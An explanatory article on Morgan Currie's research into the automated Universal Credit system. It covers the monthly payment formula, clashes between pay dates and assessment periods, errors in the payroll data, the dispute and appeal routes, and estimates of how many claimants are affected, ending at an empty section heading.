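# Morgan Currie's research on automated welfare and Universal Credit

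## How Universal Credit was automated, and how Currie came to study it, 2010 to 2021

Morgan Currie, Senior Lecturer in Data and Society at the University of Edinburgh, studies what happens when governments turn their dealings with people into data and let software act on it. A central case is Universal Credit (UC), the UK's means-tested benefit for people of working age. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs UC mostly online and calculates payments automatically. In the university's *Morgan Currie* profile, Currie describes two lines of work on UC. The first is a document analysis to map the political values and policies behind the technical design, and the second is a year-long study of how claimants interact with the payment system.

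### One benefit in place of six

UC replaced Income Support, Housing Benefit, Child Tax Credit, Working Tax Credit and the income-related forms of Jobseeker's Allowance and Employment and Support Allowance. Each had its own rules, which interacted badly. An adviser could need 45 minutes to work out whether a claimant would gain from taking a job, according to *From disaster to completion* (Timmins, 2026), a history of UC for the Institute for Government think tank. In the worst combinations, a person kept 5p of each extra pound earned.

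Tax credits had a further fault that explains much of how UC works today. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, paid them provisionally based on a family's declared income, compared this with actual income at the end of the year, and asked for much of any overpayment back. Incomes moved far more than officials had expected. Overpayments came to about £2.2 billion in the first year and stood at £9 billion when Labour left office in 2010. Designers of any in-work benefit have to balance the constant reapplication that short awards require against the large errors that long awards produce.

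In the months before the 2010 election, David Freud and Stephen Brien, who were working on the plan for senior Conservatives, at one stage found a single benefit unworkable. According to Timmins, the idea revived when they learned that HMRC would soon have Real Time Information (RTI), the payroll data that employers send in electronically, and could pass it to the DWP every month. The policy therefore depended on automation from the start.

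The coalition government published its white paper, a statement of planned legislation, in November 2010. Ministers promised that Universal Credit would bring less fraud and error, higher take-up, and a reward for any amount of work, even a few hours a week. They also wanted to spend less on administration. In *Universal Credit* (2024), Hayley Bennett, Currie and Lena Podoletz, colleagues at Edinburgh, set the reform within a wider programme of digital government and spending cuts. They describe plans for fewer Jobcentres and for 90% of claims to be made online. *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making* (Griffiths, 2021), a study of couples on the benefit, reports that about 100 Jobcentres closed between 2016 and 2018.

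The monthly cycle had a moral purpose as well as a technical one. About three quarters of employees were paid monthly, and Iain Duncan Smith, the secretary of state, wanted people out of work to get used to living that way. Griffiths says the government coded its aims for claimants' behaviour into the design. In *Listen and learn*, a report for the Resolution Foundation think tank, Clegg, Judge and colleagues (2026) accept that overpayments were a serious problem and the most important reason for monthly assessment. They find the case for imitating a salary less well supported, since a third of low-paid workers are not paid monthly.

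### Delays, costs and a pandemic

Parliament passed the Welfare Reform Act in March 2012. By then the DWP was already building software for unfinished rules. In the white paper, ministers had described the IT as a development "of moderate scale" and promised to move all 8 million households to Universal Credit by October 2017. In January 2013 reviewers from the Major Projects Authority, which oversaw large government schemes, spent two weeks on the programme and visited its developers in Warrington. Tom Loosemore, who led the visit, told Timmins that "under nearly every stone was chaos". The next month the government stopped the programme and in effect started again, with a small team building a separate digital version. That version opened in part of Sutton, in south London, in November 2014, with 24 claimants and more than 100 people overseeing them.

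The DWP had written off £34 million of software by September 2013, and by late 2014 it had written off or marked down about £130 million. The whole programme cost far more. Bennett and colleagues put spending at £1.9 billion by 2018 and cite a 2021 DWP figure of £3.8 billion for total implementation.

In June 2018 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, judged that the DWP had no practical alternative to continuing with UC, and that the £8 billion of savings it claimed were unproven. The auditors also reported that four in ten claimants on the digital service were in financial difficulty. They didn't compare these claimants with people on the older benefits, many of whom also said they were struggling, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the difficulty UC caused. The DWP did not accept that UC had caused hardship, saying that claimants could ask for an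 advance.

The best evidence for automation came two years later, during the first Covid lockdown, when the DWP received 3 million claims in three months. At the peak, claims arrived at 18 times the normal rate. The DWP moved 10,000 staff onto UC and relaxed some identity checks. The website slowed but never crashed, and the DWP reported making about 93% of payments on time. The government could add £20 a week to UC within weeks, whereas updating the older benefits' software would have taken many months. However, Griffiths notes that fraud surged when the DWP dropped face-to-face interviews for advances. Still, it is hard to see how the old system could have coped with so many claims.

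Timmins, writing in March 2026, expected the last Employment and Support Allowance claimants to move to UC later that year, about nine years behind the original plan. The DWP's *Universal Credit statistics, 29 April 2013 to 8 January 2026* (2026) put the number of people on UC in Great Britain at 8.4 million in January 2026, a million more than a year before. Northern Ireland is counted separately, and the Department for Communities' *Universal Credit quarterly publication* (2026) lists another 271,770 claimants there in May. The Resolution Foundation's *What's gone wrong with welfare?* (2026) also gives 8.4 million for May, counting people in families that receive UC, and reports that 5.2 million of them were out of work. The other 3.2 million or so were in work. Apart from the self-employed, these are the people whose awards rise and fall with the payroll data.

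### From claim to payment

People usually start a claim online, though the DWP also takes claims by telephone. They prove who they are and accept a "claimant commitment", which sets out the hours they must work or spend looking for work. They also get an online account, with a journal for messages, tasks and changes of circumstances.

The date of a claim sets the claimant's assessment period, the monthly window over which the DWP assesses their earnings and circumstances. For someone who claims on 25 March, the window runs from the 25th of each month to the 24th of the next, and the claimant cannot change it.

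RTI replaces the old income forms. Employers report each wage payment to HMRC, and the DWP's software counts the payments that fall within the assessment period. Employees don't normally have to report their earnings, but self-employed people still declare theirs every month. The system relies on paydays fitting the assessment period and on employers sending correct figures.

Once the window closes, the software works out the award. It starts from a maximum amount, made up of a standard allowance (which depends on age and on whether the claimant has a partner) and any additions for housing, children, childcare, caring or disability. For an employee with no other income and no deductions, the rest is one line of arithmetic:

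award = max(0, M − t × max(0, E − W))

M is the maximum amount and E is net earnings in the assessment period. W is the work allowance, the sum that some claimants can earn before their UC falls, and t is the taper, the share of each further pound that comes off the award. The inner "max" means that earnings below the work allowance don't reduce the award, and the outer one stops the award from going below zero.

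The Treasury set the taper at 65% in the white paper, cut it to 63% in 2017, and cut it again in late 2021 to the present 55%, the rate Duncan Smith's advisers had proposed in 2009. The work allowance, W, depends on the household. The DWP's *Rates for Income Tax, UC Benefit Rates and Social Security Contributions* (2026) gives two monthly amounts from April 2026, £710 and £427, with the lower one for awards that include help with housing costs. Only claimants who are responsible for a child, or whose health limits their capability for work, get either amount. For everyone else W is zero, so the taper applies from the first pound earned.

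Suppose a single parent who rents has an illustrative maximum amount of £1,200 and takes home £1,000 in the period. The first £427, the work allowance, does not count. The taper deducts 55% of the remaining £573, or £315.15, leaving an award of £884.85. The award would reach zero at net earnings of about £2,609. A claimant with the same maximum amount and pay but no work allowance would lose £550 and receive £650.

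Many households receive less than the formula gives, because the DWP also deducts repayments of advances and other debts from the award. According to the DWP's *Universal Credit deductions statistics June 2025 to May 2026*, about 3.3 million households, 47% of those on UC, had at least one deduction in May 2026.

Griffiths explains that a statement of the amount appears in the online account a week before payment. The DWP then pays each individual or couple through a single bank account. A claimant who applied on 25 March would finish the first assessment period on 24 April and be paid about 1 May, roughly five weeks after claiming. To cover the wait, the DWP offers an advance, an interest-free loan that it recovers from later payments over up to 24 months. Clegg and colleagues report that 56% of new recipients took one in 2024–25.

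### Three kinds of automation

It is common to call all of this AI, which lumps together techniques that have little in common and go wrong in different ways.

The monthly calculation is rule-based. Programmers turned regulations into code, and the same inputs always produce the same award. The software does not learn from past cases, and a claimant with the right figures and a calculator could check the result. A bad outcome comes from a wrong input, a coding mistake, or a rule that works as intended but is harsh on the claimant. Only the last requires a policy change, which is one reason arguments about UC's "technology" are often arguments about its rules.

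Data matching means comparing claimants' records with other datasets to find discrepancies. Griffiths describes checks on identity, address, income and occupancy against third-party records, and searches for undeclared savings, earnings or partners. A mismatch proves little by itself, since either record may be out of date. The RTI feed is similar, but the DWP uses HMRC's data as the income figure instead of comparing it with one from the claimant.

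Risk scoring can fairly be called AI, because a machine-learning model trained on past cases ranks claims by the likelihood of fraud or error. Griffiths reported in 2021 that the DWP was building a "transaction risking" system out of algorithms and profiling tools, and the department now has a model that scores requests for advances. Nobody can check such a score against a regulation, as they can an award, but they can ask how often the model is wrong and whether it is wrong more often about some groups than others.

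Bennett and colleagues recognise a similar range in the research on automated welfare, from fairly simple calculations of entitlement to machine learning that gives individuals risk scores. Their own study deals with the payment calculation, not fraud models, and findings about one cannot count as evidence about the other.

### What Currie brought to the subject

Currie studied the politics of data before turning to benefits. For a doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, finished in 2017, Currie examined how city governments' data-centred policies affected public participation. Alongside the doctorate, Currie wrote with Britt Paris and others about people who use data to challenge the authorities. One article was about "counter-data" on killings by police officers in Los Angeles County. Others were about volunteers who copied US government climate data because they feared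 it would be lost under the first Trump administration.

This work belongs to data justice, a field concerned with who gains, who loses and who decides when institutions collect and use data about people. These questions go beyond privacy and accuracy, because a benefit system could keep correct, secure records and still give claimants no say in which facts count or over what period.

Currie's particular contribution draws on agonism, a strand of political theory that treats conflict between opponents as a normal and lasting part of democracy. On this view, talk of consensus hides where power lies. "Numbers will not save us", which Currie published with Roderic Crooks in 2021, applies the idea to activists' use of data and argues that data alone do not settle political conflicts. Currie is therefore interested in how data move and persuade people, as well as in how well they represent the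 world. The dispute over the 2018 audit fits this argument fairly well. The auditors had survey figures on hardship, the DWP had its answer about advances, and the auditors described the result as "a dialogue of claim and counter-claim".

Evidence has sometimes led the government to change Universal Credit. In November 2017, after months of reports about late payments and rent arrears, ministers cut the wait for a first payment from six weeks to five. But they were under heavy pressure in Parliament, and their own backbenchers were uneasy. Crooks and Currie can accept that evidence helps when somebody has the power to press the government to act on it.

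Currie's work on automated welfare began with a study, with L. Well and J. Stewart, of ALLEGRO, the software German job centres use to calculate and pay basic income support for jobseekers. Their article, which appeared online in June 2022, examines surveillance, discretion and governance in the system. In a lecture with the same main title, *Surveillance, discretion and governance in automated welfare*, Currie explains why these matter for benefits in general. Officials can use the data to watch claimants and sort them into groups. Automation can remove the judgement a caseworker might have used. Claimants may also find it harder to learn how the state reached a decision, or to contest it.

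The lecture also drew on studies and press investigations of systems that predict claimants' behaviour and single people out for sanctions without revealing how. That criticism applies to risk scoring but not to the UC payment formula, which predicts nothing and which anyone can write down. Concerns about discretion and due process apply much better to UC payments, because in an ordinary month the system goes from payroll feed to payment without an official's involvement.

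If no caseworker makes the decision, the people who designed the software have in a sense already made it. Bennett and colleagues take this point from Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, who in 2002 described a "systems bureaucracy", a layer of administrators and designers, separate from both ministers and front-line staff, who decide how a policy works in practice. In UC, someone at that level had to decide, for instance, that awards would be calculated monthly and that the date of the claim would permanently set when each month begins.

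Currie led a project on these questions, planned to last two years and funded by a New Investigator Grant from the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder. Jay Wiggan, a lecturer in social policy, was co-investigator. In the University of Edinburgh's announcement, *Investigating the automation of social security in the UK*, Currie said the public knew little about how UC had developed or how its digital interfaces affected different groups. The team planned to work with the DWP, Citizens Advice Edinburgh and other charities, and to hold workshops where claimants could comment on the system. The university hoped designers elsewhere would use the workshops as a template for consulting claimants.

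## Following claimants through the monthly payment cycle, 2022 to early 2024

Currie's team did the fieldwork for the grant project, Automating Universal Credit, in 2022 and 2023. They interviewed 36 claimants for about 45 minutes each, in university rooms, charities' offices and cafes, or online. Eleven gave only one interview. The other 25 also gave updates every fortnight, by text or phone, for six to twelve months, then a closing interview.

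Eight more people came from a smaller project, Navigating Digital Welfare, which Hayley Bennett led with Currie as co-investigator. It ran two drop-in workshops in May 2022 at community hubs in Restalrig and Broomhouse, on opposite sides of Edinburgh. The team had a budget of under £10,000 and hoped to hear from 50 people over the two days, according to a methods report from the University of Edinburgh (2022). Participants picked the parts of UC they had dealt with, and each choice led to a set of prepared questions.

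Bennett and colleagues pooled the two sets of transcripts. Of the 44 people, 38 lived in Edinburgh, five in Dundee and one in Glasgow. Twenty had disabilities, including mental health difficulties, ADHD and dyslexia, and two were homeless. Of the 37 whose gender the researchers recorded, 27 were women. Food banks and community centres helped find participants, and some people answered flyers or notices in charity newsletters.

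Recruiting through food banks helps researchers find people who have had trouble with UC, but it is a poor way to measure how common the trouble is. The projects also had no comparison group on the older benefits. Bennett and colleagues write that most working participants did not understand their UC income, but don't say how many participants were working. The interviews can show how a payment goes wrong and what the person does next, though they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in Scotland, let alone the UK.

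### Why the team kept in touch

Most research on automated decisions studies people only once, usually after something has happened. Currie and Podoletz (2023) argue in *Emotions and Dynamic Assemblages*, a paper for the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, that this misses much of how such systems work. They call for qualitative longitudinal research, which returns to the same people over time. They treat UC as an "assemblage", a shifting arrangement of software, rules and people, in which a claimant's experience of one payment can affect how they deal with the next. An update sent while someone is still waiting for an answer also records uncertainty that a later account may understate.

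A companion paper, *Studying lived experience and automated systems* (2023), adds the practical advantage that researchers can change their methods as findings and participants' comments come in. The approach has a longer history in social policy. Neale says in *Fluid enquiry complex causality policy processes* that its strength lies in answering "how" questions about the way a process unfolds and what it means to the people in it.

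Following claimants through the monthly cycle suits UC because the award can change each month. Jill, a student whose working hours varied with her essay deadlines, told the Edinburgh researchers that it was "always a count the dates" to see whether any UC would arrive. Hannah, who worked part-time at a child contact centre, found it hard to plan when she learned the amount only a few days before payment.

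Following claimants for a year also helps because a worker paid every four weeks typically has one bad UC month in that time, as the arithmetic below shows. A researcher who asks only about the latest payment has roughly a one in twelve chance of catching it, while one who stays in touch all year should see it. However, fortnightly messages from a university may have made participants watch their payments more closely than usual.

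### The month as a condition of support

This fieldwork led to an article in *First Monday*, "Automating Universal Credit: A case of temporal governance". In it, Podoletz and Currie (2024) argue that UC requires claimants to adopt a particular schedule, the monthly assessment period, in return for support. They say UC has made this period "infrastructural" by building it into the payment software. Claimants also live by schedules that other people set, and they can lose money when these clash with the assessment period. Podoletz and Currie call this loss "temporal punitiveness".

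Some of the examples concern wages. The software counts the pay that arrives in an assessment period, regardless of how long the person worked for it. Two wages paid in the same period therefore look like a large rise in income, even if the job hasn't changed. A caseworker with the payslips might spot this immediately.

Bennett and colleagues describe Mary, a service industry worker who was paid every two weeks and fell behind with the rent because her pay dates and assessment periods did not line up. They attribute this to periods in which her employer paid her twice. On a regular fortnightly cycle, though, two paydays in a period are normal, and the problem comes from the two or so periods each year that have three.

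Fiona's employer paid her every four weeks. She did not know when two paydays would fall in the same month, or that she would have to cover her own rent that month. The DWP told her to look at her online journal, which she had already read and not understood. "Nobody has ever explained it to us," she said. She used food banks and borrowed money, and ended up owing her housing provider £600.

The other examples involve childcare. UC refunds part of what working parents pay, up to a monthly ceiling, but nurseries and childminders set their own billing dates. Currie (2024) writes in a project summary, *Metadata for Automating Universal Credit, 2022-2023*, that parents have a very narrow window to submit costs and risk getting nothing back if they miss it. Parents can also lose money because of the ceiling. Suppose UC refunds 85% of costs, up to a refund of £1,000 a month, and a parent pays two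 monthly bills of £900. The parent gets £765 for each, or £1,530 in total, if the bills count in separate periods, but only £1,000 if both count in the same period.

Bennett and colleagues left childcare out of their findings because the government announced in the 2023 budget that it would pay childcare costs up front, which they thought might remove the problem. The change did not remove it entirely. In the Upper Tribunal's 2026 decision in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v YN*, the claimant had reported two monthly childcare payments as falling within one assessment period, and Judge Wikeley allowed the DWP's appeal.

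### Lost money and unstable money

"Loss of entitlement" can mean that a claimant receives less UC over the year, or that the yearly total is correct but arrives unevenly. These problems call for different remedies, and the payment formula shows which one has occurred.

A hypothetical claimant has a maximum award of £1,200, a work allowance of £400 and monthly take-home pay of £1,000. At the 55% taper, the award in an ordinary month is £1,200 minus 55% of £600, or £870. If the employer pays one month's wages a few days early, two months' wages can fall in one period and none in the next.

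| | First period: wages | First period: award | Second period: wages | Second period: award | Total UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wage in each period | £1,000 | £870 | £1,000 | £870 | £1,740 |
| Both wages in the first | £2,000 | £320 | £0 | £1,200 | £1,520 |

The claimant has earned the same £2,000 but is permanently £220 worse off. That £220 is 55% of the £400 work allowance, which the claimant could not use in the second period because they had no wages. UC does not let people carry the allowance over. Someone without a work allowance would therefore lose nothing over the two months, though their awards would still vary widely.

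A claimant paid every four weeks has 13 paydays in a year but only 12 assessment periods, so in a typical year eleven periods contain one wage and one contains two. With the same figures, the claimant receives eleven awards of £870 and one of £320, a total of £9,890. If the DWP instead spread the year's £13,000 of wages evenly, each award would be about £824.17, and the total would be the same. The claimant loses nothing over the year, but one award is £550 lower than the others.

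The timing of the payment makes that month worse. UC arrives about a week after the period ends, so the low award comes after the second wage, often when the claimant has already spent it. In the double-payday month, the claimant receives £2,000 in wages and the usual £870 in UC from the period before. The next month, they receive £1,000 in wages and £320 in UC. A claimant who expected the drop could put £550 aside, but Fiona did not expect it, and people already behind with bills may have nothing left to save.

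For people with steady fortnightly or four-weekly wages, "temporal punitiveness" often describes a cash-flow problem. Claimants lose money overall when their pay falls below the work allowance in some assessment periods and rises above it in others. They can also lose out when the award falls to nothing, as it would with the double payday if the maximum award were £800 instead of £1,200. A nil award can close the claim, so that the person has to apply again, and it can interrupt other help that depends on receiving UC.

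The best evidence on this comes from a University of Bath study that ran at almost the same time as Currie's. For *Coping and hoping*, Griffiths and Wood (2024) interviewed 61 working claimants in 42 households every month from February 2022 to March 2023. They report that families could lose council tax support and free school meals when their monthly income fluctuated. These losses can come on top of the missing UC, and averaging the award on paper does not reverse them.

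The Bath researchers tracked earnings and household income month by month, so their study is stronger evidence than the Edinburgh interviews of how much incomes changed. Its sample was still small and qualitative. The two teams were also connected, since Rita Griffiths sat on the steering group for Navigating Digital Welfare. Their agreement is useful evidence, but weaker than agreement between independent teams.

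### The defence of monthly assessment

The government's main argument is that UC responds to what people earn now, which avoids the end-of-year debts that tax credits produced. Pete, one of the Edinburgh participants, remembered having to estimate his income for tax credits and keep updating it. He preferred a monthly calculation because "you're actually reacting to the situation that is happening to you right now".

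UC was also meant to resemble a monthly salary. The New Statesman (2017) pointed out that nearly half of the claimants in one set of data had been paid weekly in their previous job. The critics have a much stronger argument here, because a habit of monthly budgeting is no use to someone whose employer pays on a different cycle.

In court, the DWP argued more from administration, saying that a single rule about when income counts lets software handle millions of awards without an official looking at each one, and that exceptions add cost and complexity. This is a serious argument, which judges have accepted in one case and rejected in another.

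The problem was already known by then. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that brings test cases on benefits, had collected examples from claimants and their advisers in *Rough justice* (2018), a report on monthly assessment and ways to fix it. The DWP knew as well. The campaign group medConfidential (2020), which is concerned with personal data, observed that the department told claimants in its own documentation which months they would drop off UC.

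Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers brought the first case. Their employers paid them around the end of each month, and earlier when payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday. Their assessment periods began at about the same point in the month, so two wages could fall in one period, as in the table above. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in the women's favour. The judge called the DWP's "refusal to put in place a solution to this very specific problem" irrational. Irrationality is hard to prove in English public law, and courts seldom overturn a policy merely because it is harsh.

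The government changed the regulations that November. When a claimant who is paid monthly receives two salary payments in one period, the DWP can now count one of them in a different period. This deals with the £220 loss but doesn't help people paid weekly, fortnightly or four-weekly, which is why Mary and Fiona could still have problems two years later.

Sharon Pantellerisco's case tested the limits of that ruling. She was a single parent who worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, and her employer paid her every four weeks. The benefit cap, which limits the total that a household with low earnings can receive, did not apply to people who earned the equivalent of 16 hours a week at that wage. But the DWP measured earnings by the month. Sixteen hours a week comes to about 69 hours in an average month, while a four-weekly wage covers 64. She therefore fell below the threshold in eleven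 periods out of twelve, although someone with the same job and a monthly salary would have met it every time.

The High Court ruled for Pantellerisco in 2020, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2021. The appeal judges thought the DWP could reasonably keep a simple monthly test that suited an automated system, even with this result. Her treatment seems no less arbitrary than Johnson's, but the cases seem to differ in the remedy. Johnson needed a narrow exception for a predictable clash of dates, whereas a fix for Pantellerisco would have raised questions about every non-monthly pay cycle.

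CPAG notes that the DWP may still lawfully apply the cap to people in her position, and that no court has yet decided whether doing so is discrimination under human rights law. The DWP said in its evidence for the case that it was "considering reforms in relation to pay cycles".

### More frequent payments, or a different calculation

Under the "Scottish choices", claimants in Scotland, unlike those in England, can already choose to be paid UC twice a month and have the money for rent go straight to their landlord. According to the Scottish Government's evaluation, *Universal Credit Scottish choices*, 134,450 households were using twice-monthly payment in August 2020, about 32% of those eligible, and another 25,310 had tried it and stopped. CPAG's guide *Universal credit Scottish choices*, last reviewed in May 2026, lists twice-monthly payment as still available.

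It changes when the money arrives, but not how the award is calculated. In an example from Fife Council's *UC Scottish Choices Guidance for People Claiming UC*, a claimant who switches gets half of the award for a full assessment period on the usual payday and has to wait for the rest. In a month like Fiona's, a £320 award would become two payments of £160. That may help someone who runs out of money towards the end of the month, but it would not have paid her rent. Bennett and colleagues had too little data on the Scottish choices to include them in their analysis, so their interviews can't show how much the option helps.

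*Design Problems of Universal Credit & Working Single Mothers* (Currie and Podoletz, 2025), a report for the charity One Parent Families Scotland, lists three flaws in UC's automated payments: mismatched pay schedules, missed childcare refunds and wrong wage data. Reformers want the government's review of UC to consider offering twice-monthly payment more widely and letting people change their assessment period after they have claimed. They also want other benefits that depend on UC to be based on several months of earnings instead of one.

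These changes would help different people. Moving the assessment period could help a monthly-paid worker whose payday falls close to the boundary, without an official having to reassign wages each time. It wouldn't solve the problem for people paid every four weeks, because they have 13 paydays a year and only 12 assessment periods. Using several months' earnings to decide who gets free school meals or council tax support would protect families from the worst effects of a nil award without changing the UC calculation. Of the three, this looks like the best value, because it directly addresses the losses that a later payment doesn't make good.

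To calculate the four-weekly worker's own award, the DWP would have to convert wages into a monthly equivalent. In the example above, it would treat £1,000 every four weeks as £1,083.33 a month and pay about £824 each month. The government would pay no more UC over the year, and the claimant would never face the £550 gap. Irregular earnings are harder to handle because, for someone like Jill, whose hours changed all the time, the DWP would have to average several months of past pay, and the award would then be slow to rise when work dried up. Pete liked UC because it avoided this delay.

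## Payment errors, disputes and their costs to claimants, 2024

A clash of pay dates can cut an award even when every figure is right. Bennett and colleagues' 2024 article also examines what happens when the figures are wrong and how much a claimant has to do to correct them.

Currie's research builds on work on "administrative burden", the difficulties people face in dealing with a public service. In 2015 Moynihan, Herd and Harvey divided these into learning costs (finding out about a service), compliance costs (paperwork and conditions) and psychological costs (stigma, stress and loss of autonomy). They treated burdens as political because politicians can deliberately make a service hard to use.

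Bennett and colleagues think this list mixes learning and compliance, which are reasons for incurring a cost, with stress, which is itself a cost. A claimant who spends a morning on the phone about a deduction loses that time whether they are learning a rule or complying with one. The Edinburgh team therefore sort costs by whether the person loses time, money or peace of mind. A 2009 study of the older benefits used much the same division.

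Adding financial costs is the biggest change, since the 2015 scheme has no obvious place for rent arrears that follow a confusing or wrong payment. But this stretches "burden" to cover both the wrong award and the trouble of correcting it. The DWP could reduce errors without resolving disputes any faster, and a single total of "financial costs" would not show this.

The article also claims that burdens can come from the design of the system as well as from politicians and front-line staff, to whom most researchers trace them. Before Bennett and colleagues, Peeters and Widlak had connected burdens with technology in the Dutch civil registry, and Griffiths had suggested in 2021 that UC's automation might be adding burdens for some claimants. Design can also remove burdens, for example when a government uses records it already holds to enrol people automatically.

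### How a wrong figure reaches a claimant

HMRC passes employers' payroll data to the DWP every day, as the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2025) explained in *Social Security Benefits*, a written answer to Parliament. An employer can enter the wrong amount or leave somebody out. The data can also arrive late. According to *Universal credit and employee pay*, guidance from the tax charity LITRG, the DWP normally gets the figure on payday only if the employer files before 9pm. MoneySavingExpert, a consumer website, adds that a missing National Insurance number can delay the data for days while HMRC verifies it. Because the DWP uses the date it receives the data, it can count a correct wage in the wrong assessment period. Michael Simmons of the Spectator reports that UC has no mechanism for correcting wrong earnings before it calculates and pays the award.

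The employer of Tess, one of the Edinburgh participants, failed to report her wages one month and reported double the next. When no report arrives, the DWP normally treats earnings as nil, so an error like this raises one award and lowers the next. The double report corrected the error for tax purposes, but the DWP calculates UC separately for each month, so for UC it was in effect a second error.

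Tess phoned her company's HR department and contacted both the DWP and HMRC, but couldn't get her award recalculated. A DWP worker rang her to ask why her pay had dropped since the month before. She got £100 from the DWP and applied for a crisis grant from the Scottish Welfare Fund. It was the third time that a mistake at work had reduced her UC, and she didn't take it further.

Amy, by contrast, received more UC than she expected after her account showed no earnings for a month in which she had worked. Her employer told her it had reported her pay correctly. The DWP would not consider her payslips and told her to wait for HMRC's data to change. She never learned what had happened, and only avoided trouble because she noticed the extra money and saved it in case she had to pay it back.

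Alex could not tell whether a deduction was an error. The DWP was taking £14.12 a month, about £169 a year, under the heading "Debts and Loan Repayments", with no further explanation, and a Jobcentre agent could not explain it either. Claimants who don't know what a deduction is for can't judge whether to challenge it. Other participants asked strangers in Facebook groups or used calculators on independent websites.

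### Why payslips did not settle the matter

Bennett and colleagues write that claimants in these disputes "are not allowed to evidence their earnings". This is a fair description of what happened to Amy, but not of the law. Under regulation 61 of *The Universal Credit Regulations 2013*, the DWP uses the payroll feed by default, but if the reported amount appears to be materially incorrect, it must work out the earnings from whatever other evidence it thinks fit. If an employer reports a wage late, as Tess's did, the DWP may count it in the period when the employee received it.

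CPAG's *Judicial Review Pre-Action Protocol Letter Before Claim* (2026), a template for advisers threatening court action, quotes DWP guidance that staff should ask for wage slips or bank statements and compare them with the feed. Staff should refer a case to a specialist RTI Support Team only if they cannot resolve it themselves.

The DWP has some reason for caution. A bank statement shows the pay that arrived but not the tax and pension contributions deducted beforehand, and one purpose of using payroll data was to reduce fraud. But that reason is weak in Amy's case, because her payslips would have lowered her award, so she had no financial motive to forge them.

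This complicates the article's argument about design. The burden came partly from software that pays first and leaves the claimant to object, and partly from staff who didn't use their discretion, which is the older, familiar source of administrative burdens. It didn't come from the rule on evidence, because ministers' regulations gave officials the power to depart from the feed.

Disputes are slow partly because no single organisation has all the facts. The claimant tells a work coach or case manager, who may refer the matter to the RTI Support Team. If that team can't decide, it asks HMRC, which contacts the employer. Bennett and colleagues found that this took around two months, as CPAG had also found in 2021. By then the claimant has usually received at least one more payment, and some participants borrowed money or used food banks while they waited.

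### Disputes and the right of appeal

Claimants can challenge most benefit decisions by asking for a mandatory reconsideration and then appealing to an independent tribunal. A payment that changes only because of the payroll feed doesn't fit this route, because the change is not legally a "decision". For this reason, *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, describes the Real Time Information (RTI) dispute as a further stage.

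Bennett and colleagues, citing earlier work by CPAG, write that the dispute process is "not provided for in the law" and so lacks guarantees such as a deadline for a reply. This is true of the DWP's internal investigation, which has no procedure in statute, but regulation 41 of the Decisions and Appeals Regulations 2013 requires the DWP to tell anyone who disputes the earnings figure that they can ask for a formal decision. If they ask, the DWP must give one within 14 days or as soon as practicable afterwards. They can then seek a mandatory reconsideration of that decision and, if necessary, appeal.

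CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023), by Rosie Mears and Sophie Howes, says the DWP has no fixed time limit for answering a mandatory reconsideration request, although a claimant normally has a month to make one. The article has this contrast nearly backwards. Chloe, a claimant Mears and Howes interviewed in October 2022, had been waiting for an answer since 30 May.

Appeal rights may not help claimants much if nobody tells them about those rights. Mears and Howes found that payment notices told people to request a mandatory reconsideration without explaining that a dispute about earnings first needs a formal decision. One claimant, Ben, followed the notice and took a bank statement to the Jobcentre to show that he had not been paid that month. His work coach insisted on a "technical investigation", could not say how long it would take, and eventually told him to leave. Another claimant,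 Syeda F, met the same refusal and won on appeal. CPAG found that even when an investigation finished, staff gave the result in a journal message with no notice of appeal rights.

Unlike the Edinburgh study, the CPAG study examines whether UC meets the standards of transparency, fair procedure and lawfulness. Its evidence on procedure is stronger. The researchers interviewed 28 claimants and 13 welfare rights advisers, made about 50 freedom of information requests and obtained DWP training materials. They also used CPAG's Early Warning System, a bank of problem cases, which cannot show how common a problem is. The Edinburgh interviews provide more detail about how a dispute affects someone's life.

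CPAG also found that when the DWP corrects an award, the new payment statement overwrites the old one, so the claimant cannot compare them. This is a worse problem than the one Alex met. In *You reap what you code*, a shorter article on the research, Mears writes that none of the failings is an inevitable result of digitalisation. Bennett and colleagues accept that monthly updating may have reduced the yearly burden of tax credit debts, and Pete preferred it to tax credits. But a payroll error does much more immediate damage under UC, because next month's rent depends on the figure.

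### How many people are affected

Currie and Podoletz told the Guardian that at most one in 18 working claimants had disputed their earnings data in a year. The figure is "at most" because one person can raise several disputes. MoneySavingExpert later wrote that around one in 18 "were impacted by an RTI-related error in 2022", but the figure was based on disputes rather than confirmed errors. Claimants who dispute their data may be mistaken, or the data may be correct and the monthly rule harsh, as with a double payday. Some errors also go undisputed because claimants never notice them, and people like Tess may give up.

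Formal complaints about the DWP's service are separate from these disputes and far fewer. The DWP recorded 3,930 complaints about UC in the last quarter of 2025.

In one parliamentary answer, the DWP said that 99.8% of employers' returns supporting UC claims over 12 months were correct. That is a share of returns, and a worker has many returns in a year. If each return had an independent 0.2% chance of being wrong, about 2.4% of monthly-paid workers and nearly 10% of weekly-paid workers would have at least one error in a year. The true shares would be lower, because payroll faults tend to repeat and so errors cluster among the same workers. The government's 0.2% is also closer than it first appears to the figure of one in 18 claimants a year, which works out at roughly one disputed award in 216, or just under 0.5%, if each claimant has twelve awards.

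Stephen Timms (2025), the minister responsible, said in a written answer, *Social Security Benefits*, that fewer than 1% of the RTI disputes the DWP processed ended in the claimant's favour. This figure is more awkward for the critics. Applied to one in 18 working claimants, it would mean that fewer than one in 1,800 had a proven error. Most disputes may be unfounded, but it is equally possible that the process rarely accepts claimants' evidence, as Amy and Ben described. It is impossible to tell which without the reasons for the refusals.

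Outsiders can't easily check. CPAG asked for average processing times and learned that the DWP does not collate them. Another minister, Jo Churchill, told Parliament in February 2024 that even the number of disputes was not readily available and would cost too much to produce. But the DWP must have had some count of disputes by July 2025 to work out Timms's percentage.

The highest estimate comes from The Spectator's *Revealed* (2025). Among 1,265 members of the shopworkers' union USDAW who said they claimed UC, 23% reported problems because the DWP had the wrong amount or date for their pay. This isn't an error rate either, because the respondents chose to answer a union survey and the common complaints included double paydays for people paid every four weeks. A government spokesman replied that less than 1% of cases "do not match" and that claimants could submit evidence.

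Bad data probably affect a small share of payments in any month and a noticeably larger share of workers over a year. Even 0.2% of the roughly 3.2 million claimants in work would be about 6,400 people.

### The claim about single mothers

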